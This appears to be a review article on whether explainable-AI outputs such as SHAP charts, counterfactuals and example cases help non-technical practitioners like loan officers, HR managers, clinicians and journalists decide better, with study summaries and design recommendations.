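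Noticing errors can also distort experts' trust. Ford and Keane describe a study by Nourani, King and Ragan in which subject experts trusted a system more when they saw its correct answers before its errors than when they saw the errors first. The order made no difference to novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy. An experienced loan officer might therefore catch a model's early mistakes and then distrust it for longer than its accuracy warrants.

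### Does supplying the missing knowledge help?

None of these comparisons shows what would happen if people received training. The AI students in the robot experiment had chosen to study AI, and may have liked numbers before the course began. Ehsan and colleagues note that they did not assign people to the groups at random, and that the groups could also have differed in their familiarity with technology.

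There is some evidence that people benefit from receiving subject knowledge along with the AI's advice. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which people with no expertise in lending made investments with the help of an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Some of them also received information on why each factor matters in lending. This group made fewer risky investments than the others, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and trusted the assistant less.

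This suggests that a bank's new loan officers may need lessons in lending at least as much as lessons in AI. It also fits the results with digits, where people also needed to know the subject to recognise bad advice. However, lessons in lending wouldn't teach an officer to read a SHAP chart.

Ehsan and colleagues propose training for the opposite problem, too much faith in numbers. They would show AI students cases in which a robot's numbers are faulty, and show people without AI knowledge that numbers they can't understand can be meaningless. They also want AI degrees to include courses that examine data and its limits more critically, but they have tested none of these proposals.

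### Which knowledge helps with which mistake

| Mistake | What seems to help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong output | Subject knowledge | Ford and Keane: people rejected 77% of errors in a familiar script and 43% in an unfamiliar one |
| Treating the model's behaviour as fact about the world | Subject knowledge | Bobek and colleagues: all 13 mushroom experts insisted on identifying the species |
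| Overlooking missing information | A clear idea of what the explanation is for, and perhaps AI background | *The explanation dialogues*: comments from nine lawyers; Abarca and colleagues: ratings from ten AI experts |
| Misreading the chart itself | Perhaps AI background, but not subject knowledge or law | Lawyers and mushroom experts both struggled, and no study here tested AI experts separately |
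| Trusting numbers because they are numbers | Neither AI background nor the lack of it | Ehsan and colleagues: written comments from both groups |

Only the first row is based on answers that researchers could mark as right or wrong, and the people who gave those answers were not professionals making judgments in their own field. The other rows are based on ratings, comments and interviews.

The table suggests that the loan officer's experience will help her most with the applicant's file and least with the chart. Even if she doesn't know what "+17.5" means, she may recognise that a score of 70 is too low for someone with a secure job, which is useful but doesn't require an explanation.

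These studies included very few professionals. Nine lawyers judged explanations but did not decide on any loans. Of the 13 mushroom experts, seven were amateurs, although most of the 13 held official certificates for identifying mushrooms. Even if nine people chosen at random from a profession all avoided a mistake, as many as 28% of their colleagues could still make it (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). For 13 people, the figure is 21%. Neither group was chosen at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

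Researchers study domain experts much more often than the 6% in Peters and Carman's review suggests. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* covers 79 evaluations with users, published from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 29 focused on domain experts such as radiologists and fraud analysts, 33 on general users, and 17 on a mixture of technical and non-technical users. The two reviews probably differ because the teams searched and sorted papers differently. But testing only radiologists cannot show whether their medical knowledge protected them from a mistake. Researchers would also have to give the same explanations and questions to people who lack that knowledge.

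## Do explanations help non-experts make better decisions?

People can understand an explanation and still decide badly, so researchers testing whether explanations help must measure how well people decide. They also need separate results for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, because an explanation can make people follow the model more often without improving their decisions.

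Suppose the bank's model gives correct advice on 80 out of 100 applications. This table uses invented numbers to compare an officer's decisions without explanations, with explanations that make the advice more persuasive, and with explanations that help her tell good advice from bad.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Helpful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice she accepts (of 80) | 64 | 70 | 70 |
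| Wrong advice she accepts (of 20) | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Times she agrees with the model | 72 | 84 | 74 |
| Right decisions | 76 | 76 | 86 |

With the persuasive explanations, the officer accepts six more pieces of correct advice and six more pieces of wrong advice. She therefore agrees with the model 84 times instead of 72, but makes the same number of right decisions. With the helpful explanations, she agrees with the model only slightly more often than she did at the start, but makes ten more right decisions.

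For any yes-or-no decision, the arithmetic is

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,r+(1-a)(1-w)$$

where $a$ is the share of advice that is correct, $r$ the share of correct advice that the officer accepts, and $w$ the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Without explanations, this gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76.

By this formula, an explanation can improve accuracy even if its content is worthless. If it made the officer 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, her accuracy would rise by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. Whenever a model is right more than half the time, a general push towards agreement improves accuracy. An officer who accepted everything would be right 80 times, four more than she manages by using her own judgement. The bank could get the same gain by telling officers to defer to the model, and either way it would lose the human check on the model's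 mistakes.

### Advice with and without an explanation

A fair test needs at least three groups: people who decide alone, people who get the AI's advice, and people who get the advice with an explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment of this kind with 300 crowd workers. Half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and the other half predicted whether people in the US census had a high income. The AI was correct about 69% of the time on the first task and 84% on the second. The explanations were anchors, the short rules that Bobek and colleagues also showed to mushroom experts. Each participant made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

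On the income task, participants with AI advice did better than those without, but adding explanations made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, the three groups did not differ significantly. Only 14 of the 200 participants who received advice were more accurate than the AI, ten who saw no explanations and four who did. Explanations didn't significantly change how often people followed the AI or how confident they were.

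Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without a group that got the AI's advice but no explanation, they could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explainable AI improves decisions, when the benefit came from the advice. But they planned the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from the explanations.

Two other early experiments found signs of harm. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (preprint 2018, final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate property prices. According to Alufaisan and colleagues, the explanations overloaded people with information and made them worse at detecting the AI's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, as in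 the middle column of the invented table.

These results are five years old, and researchers have since tested more kinds of explanation. The study closest to the bank's situation is Cau and Spano's *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (2025). They recruited 288 people online, who on average reported little experience of approving loans, and divided them into six groups. One group decided without AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. The other four each saw all this plus a different kind of explanation: SHAP shares, three similar past cases, an anchor rule, or three counterfactuals. Everyone practised on eight loans with feedback, then decided on eight more without feedback.

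The researchers expected SHAP to produce the most accurate decisions, but they found no significant difference in accuracy between any two of the six groups, including the group without AI. One reason may be that the AI was right on only 63% of the loans participants saw, although the screen gave its accuracy as 83%.

Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but their main test supports this only weakly. The result (p = 0.015) missed the 0.01 threshold they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. An unplanned follow-up analysis suggests that counterfactuals helped mainly on the loans that the AI got wrong. Help on those loans would be the most valuable, but each participant saw only about three of them. Participants also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP. If the benefit is real, a bank that chose explanations by asking its loan officers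 which were clearest would miss it.

The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. When confidence was high, the odds that participants agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high as when it was low. For someone who has to decide quickly, a single percentage is probably easier to use than a list of reasons. But relying on it is risky, because participants often followed the AI when it was confident and wrong.

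Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, later combined part of the loan data with data from a similar experiment on job applications. They compared explanations of the individual case with rules and summaries of the model's general behaviour. When the AI was right, people made more accurate decisions with explanations of the individual case. But in those cases, an accurate decision is one that agrees with the AI, so the result shows only that these explanations increased agreement.

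When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of the individual case seemed to reduce overreliance among people who do not particularly enjoy hard thinking and increase it among people who do. The second group may have thought about the explanation until they convinced themselves it was right. This finding comes from only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041). The analysis also left out everyone who had received no explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

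### Explanations that people barely read

All these comparisons assume that participants read the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) made the same assumption in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, but discovered by accident that their participants often didn't read them.

Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, so that the university could offer help to those at risk. For each of 15 students, participants made a first prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts about the student had most influenced it, shown as coloured highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

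In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation. It told participants to choose the obviously wrong option. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction. In 45% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation before making their final choice.

Participants who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took longer, which counts against the researchers' first explanation, that participants had not taken the task seriously. Agreement with the AI did matter. When its answer matched their first choice, participants took only about half as long over their final one, and on the case with the hidden instruction, it matched everyone's first choice. People seem to skip an explanation when they see no reason to doubt the answer. This is a sensible way to save time,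 but it means that explanations won't help people catch errors they share with the AI.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 43% of the time. A useful explanation would make people switch often when the AI is right and rarely when it is wrong.

| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
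| Text explanation, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text explanation, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text explanations persuaded people without AI experience to change their minds about three times in four, almost regardless of whether they should have. People with experience did better with the text, mostly because they were harder to persuade. Bar charts misled these same people slightly more often than they helped them. Spillner and colleagues did not test whether the differences between groups could be due to chance.

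Only the text and the bar chart clearly increased switching, although the highlighting contained the same type of information. This difference may not be due to the format, because the researchers collected the data in two rounds with different AIs. The groups with no explanation and with highlighting received suggestions that the researchers had scripted, whereas the groups with text and bar charts received suggestions from a real model. The two AIs were equally accurate, but they may have made different mistakes.

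Overall, participants improved from 65.5% correct on their first choices to 72.3% on their final ones. The AI was correct 73% of the time, so on average they would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion.

### Professionals

Few studies have tested whether professionals such as doctors and journalists use explanations better than crowd workers do, and the results are mixed. Professionals might have an advantage because they know their subjects far better, and subject knowledge helped people reject wrong answers in Ford and Keane's experiment with handwritten digits.

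The most worrying evidence comes from medicine. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) published *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* in the medical journal *JAMA*. They gave hospital clinicians diagnostic advice from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased, and the biased advice made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Some clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of a chest X-ray, but these did not protect them from the bias. Regulators often hope that a professional who can see a model's reasons will notice when they are bad, and this experiment is direct evidence against relying on that.

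*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared professionals with laypeople. In the study, 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists judged how truthful eight news stories were, first alone and then with ratings from a simulated AI. The researchers had the AI mislabel two of the stories, one true and one fake. One version of the AI gave only the rating. Another added a readability score and highlighted emotional language and claims that bore on the story's truthfulness. The third added a short written explanation of why the story was true or false. People wrote all the explanations, so the study tested what a very good system might produce.

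| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |
| AI | 75% | |

The crowd workers ended up more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone, which is rare in this literature. The journalists' accuracy hardly changed. They had less room to improve, and they were better at the task than the AI, so they were right to ignore most of its advice.

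Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations raised the crowd workers almost to the journalists' level, but the evidence for this is limited. The journalists were significantly more accurate than the crowd workers with highlighting, but not with written explanations. Only ten journalists saw the written explanations, too few to establish that the two groups were equally good. The difference between the groups was also not significant when the AI gave only a rating (p = 0.06). The researchers' main accuracy results don't include a more direct test, which would compare crowd workers who had written explanations with crowd workers who had none.

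The explanations affected opinions more clearly. Crowd workers who saw either kind rated the AI as more trustworthy, more useful and easier to understand. They were also more likely than the journalists to agree with the AI on the two stories it mislabelled, and the researchers report that written explanations in particular led crowd workers to trust it blindly. The journalists' knowledge protected them somewhat from the AI's mistakes, but the explanations did not protect them further.

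A misleading explanation can lead professionals to trust a model they would otherwise reject. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) tested this with people who had a background in law or criminal justice. They judged a bail-decision model that relied on race and gender. Some of them saw an explanation that accurately reproduced the model's outputs but replaced race and gender with acceptable inputs that correlate with them. These participants knew that using race or gender would be objectionable, but the explanation hid that the model did so, and they were far more willing to trust it. The experiment measured trust rather than decisions about defendants, so it doesn't show how often misleading explanations lead to wrong decisions.

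Explanations also helped domain experts in two experiments described in *Knowing (Not) to Know*. The experts made predictions and could hand any case over to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability to do the task, and as a result they delegated more cases and did so more effectively. Unlike the other uses of explanations in this section, this one required people to learn which cases they should not decide themselves, rather than to find the flaw in a particular piece of advice.

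### The average across studies

The most recent meta-analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), pools the varied results of 27 articles, three times as many as an earlier meta-analysis from 2022. Haag separates two comparisons that people often confuse. People who received AI advice with explanations performed better than people with no AI, but only slightly better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations.

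The small gain may be an overestimate, because studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger effects. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. Similarly, Cau and Spano did not find a best option among their four kinds of explanation. These results suggest that a bank is unlikely to solve the problem by switching from one standard method to another.

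A third, stricter comparison is whether people and AI together do better than whichever of them is better alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) used this comparison to reanalyse 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, a difference measured in standard deviations. If people's accuracy in a study typically varied by 10 percentage points around the average, a *g* of −0.3 would mean the combination was about three points worse than the better of the two alone.

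| Explained advice compared with | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Is the whole system useful? | Better performance, 4,589 participants (Haag) |
| The same kind of advice, unexplained | Is it worth adding explanations? | Small gain, 7,706 participants (Haag) |
| The better of human and AI alone | Should they decide together? | *g* = −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it (Berger and colleagues) |

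"Feedback" in the last row means that participants learned the correct answer after each case. Berger and colleagues argue that explanations are useful only if people can learn over time when to believe them. An officer who sees how past loans turned out might notice that the model is usually wrong when its explanation depends heavily on a recent change of job. Without that information, she can judge the explanation only by how reasonable it sounds. Most of the studies gave participants no chance to learn this. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

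The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is tentative. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none of them compared groups with and without it, so those ten may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The positive figure of 0.30 has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. The negative figure is more certain, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. In one counterexample, Alufaisan and colleagues gave participants feedback on all 50 decisions, and explanations still made no detectable difference.

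The idea would also be hard to apply in lending. Borrowers take years to repay, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A loan officer could therefore get feedback on mistaken approvals, but almost none on mistaken refusals.

### Can the reader check the explanation?

The strongest positive result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner and colleagues, 2024), in which inspectors at an electronics factory looked at pictures of products and decided which were defective. All of them received an AI's judgement of each product, and some also saw a heatmap, a kind of saliency map. Inspectors with the AI's judgement alone had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, and those who also saw the heatmap had 96.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective products that inspectors caught and the share of sound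 products that they passed.

This is the demanding comparison, between explained advice and the same advice unexplained, and the participants were doing their own job. The researchers also ran a version with people who were not inspectors. With heatmaps, a larger share of the products they rejected was also defective, and they were no slower (about 4.5 seconds per image in both groups).

The heatmap may have helped because it marks something the inspector can check. If it highlights a corner of a circuit board, she can look there, see whether the part is damaged, and overrule the AI if she disagrees. She doesn't have to know what a baseline is or how the software calculated the colours. A loan officer can't check a SHAP chart this way, because no document in the applicant's file shows whether income really deserved 17.5 points.

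This idea would explain several of the other results. Alufaisan and colleagues noticed that the earlier experiments in which explanations helped used photographs of food and hotel reviews, whereas those that found no benefit used tables of facts about defendants, borrowers or houses. They suggested that explanations may help only with highly intuitive material. Anyone can check from a photograph of a meal whether the AI has correctly identified the cheese, but a rule about a defendant's age and previous offences is much harder to verify.

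The hotel reviews fit less well, though. Participants in Lai and Tan's experiment had to tell genuine reviews from fake ones, and the explanations helped even though a reader can't confirm that a review is fake by looking at a highlighted word. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which reanalyses an experiment on deceptive text, argues instead that people were so poor at the task by themselves that almost any information from the model helped. Cau and Spano note that in Lai and Tan's results, participants who saw explanations were about as accurate as those who were simply told that the AI performed well. The explanations may have worked by encouraging people to defer to a model that was better at the task than they were.

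The same could be partly true of the factory. Balanced accuracy alone doesn't show whether inspectors followed a good model more faithfully or caught its mistakes. Heatmaps may also help by directing attention to small defects that inspectors would otherwise overlook, which would be useful even if nobody ever used a heatmap to overrule the AI.

The results for Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians are the hardest to reconcile with this idea. Like the inspectors, they saw explanations laid over an image and knew what to look for, but the explanations did not protect them. An inspector can usually see whether there is a defect at the marked spot, while a clinician still has to interpret a marked area of a lung, where the same shadow may be compatible with more than one disease. Marking a place is therefore enough only if looking there settles the question. Senoner and colleagues did find a benefit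 for radiologists who examined chest X-rays for lung lesions, a task much closer to the inspectors' because a lesion is either visible at the marked spot or not.

In the news experiment, the written explanations made claims about a story that readers could look up, but crowd workers still followed wrong ratings. Most people won't spend several minutes verifying a claim when the explanation already sounds convincing, and Spillner and colleagues' participants often didn't even read theirs. To help people decide better, an explanation probably also has to make checking almost as quick as accepting.

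Nobody seems to have directly tested whether explanations help more when people can easily check them. A direct test would keep the model, the advice and the participants the same, and vary only how easily people could verify the explanation. Ease of checking is a plausible reason for the differences in existing results, but the studies also differ in their tasks, their models and the skill of their participants.

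The loan officer can check only part of an explanation. If the software reports that a missed payment in March lowered the applicant's score, she can open the file and see whether the payment was really missed or the bank recorded it against the wrong account. She can't look up how much a missed payment should lower the score. The explanation could therefore help her catch a model that uses false information, but it would help her much less with a model that uses correct information and weighs it badly.

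## How should explanations change for practitioners without technical training?

A team can improve an explanation for a loan officer in five steps. It makes sense to take them in order, because the team can't choose a chart until it knows what the officer wants to find out, and a good chart won't help if she doesn't recognise the inputs in it. Some steps have better evidence behind them than others.

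| Step | Best evidence so far | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which decision the explanation is for | Interviews | Finance professionals, employment counsellors, decision subjects |
| Use inputs the reader understands | Small user studies and rating scales | Child-welfare screeners, the general public |
| Choose a form that answers the reader's question | Tests with right and wrong answers | HR managers, people recruited online |
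| State what the explanation leaves out | Argument | Nobody |
| Make the reader think before accepting the output | A test of decisions | People recruited online |

Only the third step has a large comprehension test with practitioners behind it, and its results are mostly discouraging.

### Start from the decision

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) provides a list of questions to start from. It draws on interviews with 20 designers of AI products about what users ask, such as why a system gave one output, why it did not give another, and what would happen if an input changed. A team can go through the list with a few loan officers and keep the questions that come up in the officers' work. But the list comes from people in the technology industry, who may not know what people outside it would ask.

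In *Information that matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2025) let 24 people with little or no experience of AI question a researcher about a system before they had to vote on whether to adopt it. Half considered a system that predicts job-seekers' chances of employment, and half considered a wristband that monitors older people and detects falls. Participants had two 15-minute periods for questions, and in the second they could consult a shortened version of Liao and colleagues' list.

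Participants asked 69 questions about the system's context, including 18 about why anyone wanted to introduce it and 19 about how the introduction would work. Six of the participants were personnel counsellors, likely users of the employment system. One of them asked whether judging people by their educational background would mean losing potential workers, which a SHAP chart can't show.

Participants who thought a system was risky tended to ask about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. The answers made participants more confident in their votes, but some had trouble judging how much they understood, or relied on somebody else to understand.

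These people were deciding whether to adopt a system, whereas a loan officer has to decide on one applicant. Her questions about the bank's motives need answering once, perhaps in a handbook or a training session, and would only clutter the explanation in each file. For the file itself, the team might arrive at a list like this:

| The officer's question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did this applicant score 70 and not 75? | A counterfactual |
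| Did the model have the right facts? | The inputs, with the source of each |
| What did the model not know? | A list of relevant facts outside its data |
| How often is it wrong about people like her? | Error rates for comparable past applicants |

A standard chart can fail to answer the reader's question. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals for their preprint *Trade-offs in Financial AI*. One had worked on a credit model for a bank in Asia. The model used unusual inputs, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. The interviewee showed SHAP plots to the business team, who could not understand them because the team was "so used to the regression coefficients".

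A regression coefficient shows how much the output changes when an input rises by one unit, but a SHAP share doesn't. The interviewee ended up sorting the inputs by hand into those that raised the score as they increased, those that lowered it, and those with a more complicated effect. This answered the question the business team was used to asking. However, the account is one person's recollection, and no one tested whether the team understood the new version.

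Commercial software for recruiters has a similar problem. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) looked at dashboards that vendors advertise to human resources (HR) departments. One dashboard ranked a candidate first without giving a reason, although the candidate's skills matched the job much less well than those of the candidates below. An HR manager would want to know why that candidate came first, and a general list of the factors that matter most in the model might not help.

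Interviewing a few officers takes little effort compared with building a model. The case for doing so still rests mostly on reasoning, because none of these studies compared explanations designed around users' questions with explanations designed without them.

### Use inputs the reader understands

An explanation that refers to inputs can't be clearer than those inputs. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, give the example of a bank that explains a refusal by citing the applicant's low "income" and low "character". Most people know what income is, but "character" could mean many things.

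Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that even a simple model is hard to understand if its inputs are hard to understand. Developers often reshape data to suit the computation. They might split "type of employment" into several yes-or-no columns and replace income with its distance from the average, so the reader would see "employment_3 = 0, income = −0.4". Zytek and colleagues recommend converting inputs back into the reader's terms before displaying them. This takes programming time but doesn't make the model less accurate, because the model still receives the same data.

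Their advice draws on work with child-welfare screeners, who decide whether a report about a child needs investigating. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a tool that Zytek, Liu and colleagues built with screeners to show how much each factor contributed to a model's risk prediction. They tried it with 12 non-experts and 13 experts. These studies were much closer to real use than an online survey, but they were small and mainly gathered feedback on the design, so they can't show whether the tool led to better decisions about children.

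A team also has to find out which inputs its readers understand, and Rossberg and colleagues developed their scale for this purpose. People rate statements about an input from 1 to 5, with eight statements for a number, such as debt, and nine for a category, such as type of degree. Most are about what the input means and how it is measured, such as "I know what this feature measures", and the last three are about whether it belongs in the decision.

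To validate the scale, Rossberg and colleagues recruited 1,440 people online. Each rated three of nine inputs from lending, medicine and hiring. The researchers used half the participants' answers to find two groups of statements that people answered in similar ways, and the other half's answers to check that the same groups appeared again. By most measures of fit, they did. The comparative fit index, which should be at least 0.90, was about 0.99 for both versions of the scale. But the RMSEA, a stricter measure of error, was 0.092 for the version for numbers, above the limit of 0.08. The researchers attribute this to the structure of the data.

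This kind of validation shows that the statements belong together, but not that people with high scores understand the input. An officer may be sure she knows what "payment record" means without realising that it leaves out rent. The scale also partly measures approval. The researchers rejected a focus group's suggestion to ask about fairness and bias because they didn't consider this part of understanding, but one of the final statements is "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome". An officer who understands postcodes but objects to their use would give them a lower score. A bank that uses the scale should therefore look at the two groups of statements separately, and add a few questions with right and wrong answers.

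Developers can also use the ratings while they build a model. Rossberg (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, penalizes inputs that people don't understand, much as earlier methods penalized inputs that were expensive to collect. *Improving Explanations* (2026) tested a version of this method on two data sets. The models used inputs that were easier to understand but lost some accuracy. The explanations looked clearer "at face value", but the researchers had not yet collected feedback from users.

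### Choose a form that answers the question

Once the team knows the question and the inputs, it can choose how to present the answer. For SHAP, the usual options are three kinds of chart:

- A *bar chart* gives each input its own bar.
- A *waterfall plot* lays the bars end to end, from the average prediction to the actual one.
- A *force plot* puts all the bars on one line, where inputs that raise the prediction push against inputs that lower it.

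In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared these charts in two experiments with 546 people recruited online. The first was open only to people with at least a bachelor's degree, and the second recruited a similar group. Each participant saw two of the charts, which explained predicted Boston house prices, and answered nine questions about each.

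Participants did about equally well with the bar chart and the waterfall plot, although the waterfall plot was designed to show how the shares add up. They did worse with the force plot in the first experiment. Using a regression, the researchers estimated that a typical participant would answer a basic question, such as whether an input was among the three most important, correctly about 87% of the time with a bar chart and 77% with a force plot. For questions about the combined effect of several inputs, the figures were about 49% and 40%. The difference was largest when people saw the force plot first, and it looked smaller in the second experiment, which used a redesigned force plot.

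Collaris and colleagues recommend avoiding force plots and tentatively prefer bar charts. This advice is easy to follow and seems to apply to readers with and without an AI background, since people who said they knew more about AI found the charts slightly more informative but did slightly worse on the questions. But even with the better charts, people answered only about half of the harder questions correctly, so choosing the right chart solves only a small part of the problem.

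Kalff and Simbeck tested different kinds of explanation on the people who would use them. They showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked three job applicants, then the same dashboard with one of three explanations added. "Important features" named the inputs that mattered for each applicant. "What if?" gave a counterfactual, for example that an applicant would rank higher if he expected a salary below €53,000. "Ranking criteria" listed the model's general criteria for ranking applicants.

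Each time, the managers judged five statements about the dashboard, choosing "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". Someone who guessed would get 1.67 right on average. The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after the addition, grouped by how much the managers said they knew about AI. A dagger marks a statistically significant change.

| Addition | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
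|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35† |
| What if? | 2.93 → 2.36† | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17† | 2.68 → 2.20† | 2.48 → 2.04† |

All three additions raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard by 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 5, but only the managers with high AI literacy who saw the names of the important inputs understood it better. The researchers are cautious about this result because that group started from an unusually low score. Chance could explain a rise to about 2.4, the level of the other managers with high AI literacy, but it is unlikely to explain a rise to 3.35, so the names probably did help.

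Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, so tiredness may have lowered some of the later scores. But it can't easily explain why ranking criteria did worse than important features, because the researchers assigned the additions at random. Kalff and Simbeck think the criteria overwhelmed people. Or managers may have read too much into them, for example by assuming the first-placed applicant met every criterion, when the right answer was "you can't tell". The published scores are totals, so they don't show which kind of mistake was more common.

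A team that wants to use similar past cases has to decide which ones to show. The usual method picks the cases closest to the new one. Ford and Keane used this method in an earlier experiment with handwritten digits, where people missed many of the network's errors in an unfamiliar script. Ford and Keane (2025) tried showing typical examples instead in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*.

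Their software first builds a standard image $P_c$ for each digit $c$ by taking the median of every pixel across the training images of that digit. It uses LIME and a related global method to find the regions that matter most for recognising the digit. Then it gives each training image $N$ a score for how far it departs from the standard image in those regions:

$$L=\rho\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\lVert M^i\odot(N-P_c)\right\rVert_2^2$$

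Here $M^i$ marks one important region, $\odot$ keeps only the pixels inside it, $k$ is the number of regions (seven in the experiment), and $\rho$ is a weight the researchers set to 1. The software shows the three images with the lowest scores. The formula uses the digit the network predicts, but not the input image itself. If the network labels a 4 as a 7, the user sees three typical 7s and can notice that the input image doesn't look like them.

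The researchers tested this with 98 people recruited online, using the same unfamiliar script.

| Result | Closest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the network's answers | 65% | 70% |
| Incorrect judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Seconds per image | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| Agreement with the network's errors (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |

Participants who saw typical examples were no more willing to reject the network's correct answers. They didn't find the examples more helpful or trust the system more, so a survey of users would have missed the improvement.

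The benefit is modest, and Ford and Keane did not test it with practitioners. It may also be harder to achieve in lending, because banks refuse applicants for many different reasons, whereas all 7s look roughly alike. A "typical refused applicant" could therefore combine features that few real applicants share.

### Say what the explanation cannot tell

In two of their experiments' questions, Collaris and colleagues asked what would happen to the predicted price if an input increased. The right answer was that the chart didn't show this, but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. The researchers suspect that people relied on common sense, for example that more crime lowers house prices. These participants made the same mistake as someone who concludes from "income +17.5" that a higher income would raise the applicant's score.

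A general warning, such as "SHAP values are approximations and require caution", wouldn't prevent this, because it leaves out the conclusion people draw. A specific warning might prevent it, such as "These points do not show what would happen if her income changed." But none of the studies discussed here tested specific warnings, and there is reason to expect little from them. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, a note about the scope of a chart did not stop most people from reading too much into it. Many people, like most of Spillner and colleagues' participants, may also not read the warning at all.

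Where possible, it is probably better to supply missing information than to warn officers about it. If officers are likely to wonder what a higher income would do, the software can run the model again with a higher income and print the result. The team can keep warnings for questions the software can't answer, such as whether a pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay. One or two sentences of warning take up little space, but a longer list would distract officers from the explanation.

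### Ask for the reader's own judgement first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people consider an AI's suggestion instead of simply accepting it. The 199 participants decided which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. In one version, they made their own choice before they saw the AI's. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they asked.

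Taken together, these versions reduced overreliance compared with just showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced it most. People who enjoy hard thinking also benefited more than others, so the officers who most need help may benefit least.

Making officers wait for a score also takes time. At 30 seconds per score, an officer with 40 files a day would lose 20 minutes. Evite and colleagues' interviewees describe staff with strict targets, such as financial crime investigators who must clear each case within one to three days. Asking officers for a first judgement adds less time, because they should read the file anyway.

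Making a judgement first doesn't guarantee that people will read the explanation. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study also made their own prediction first, and they still tended to skip the explanation when the AI agreed with them. A bank could therefore ask officers for a written reason only when they disagree with the model. This would save time, but it wouldn't catch mistakes that officers and the model share.

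### The credit explanation, before and after

The loan officer's explanation might originally be a single line: "Score 70, declined. Income +17.5, payment record +12.5." The following version applies all five steps, using invented details about the payslips and late bills.

| Part of the screen | What the officer reads |
|---|---|
| Before the score | Income: £38,000 a year, from payslips. Payment record: two bills paid late in the past two years, in March and April. Would you lend to this applicant? What is your main reason? |
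| Result | The model's score is 70. The bank lends at 75 or above, so the recommendation is to refuse. |
| What would have changed it | With an income of £42,000 and the same payment record, the score would have been 75. |
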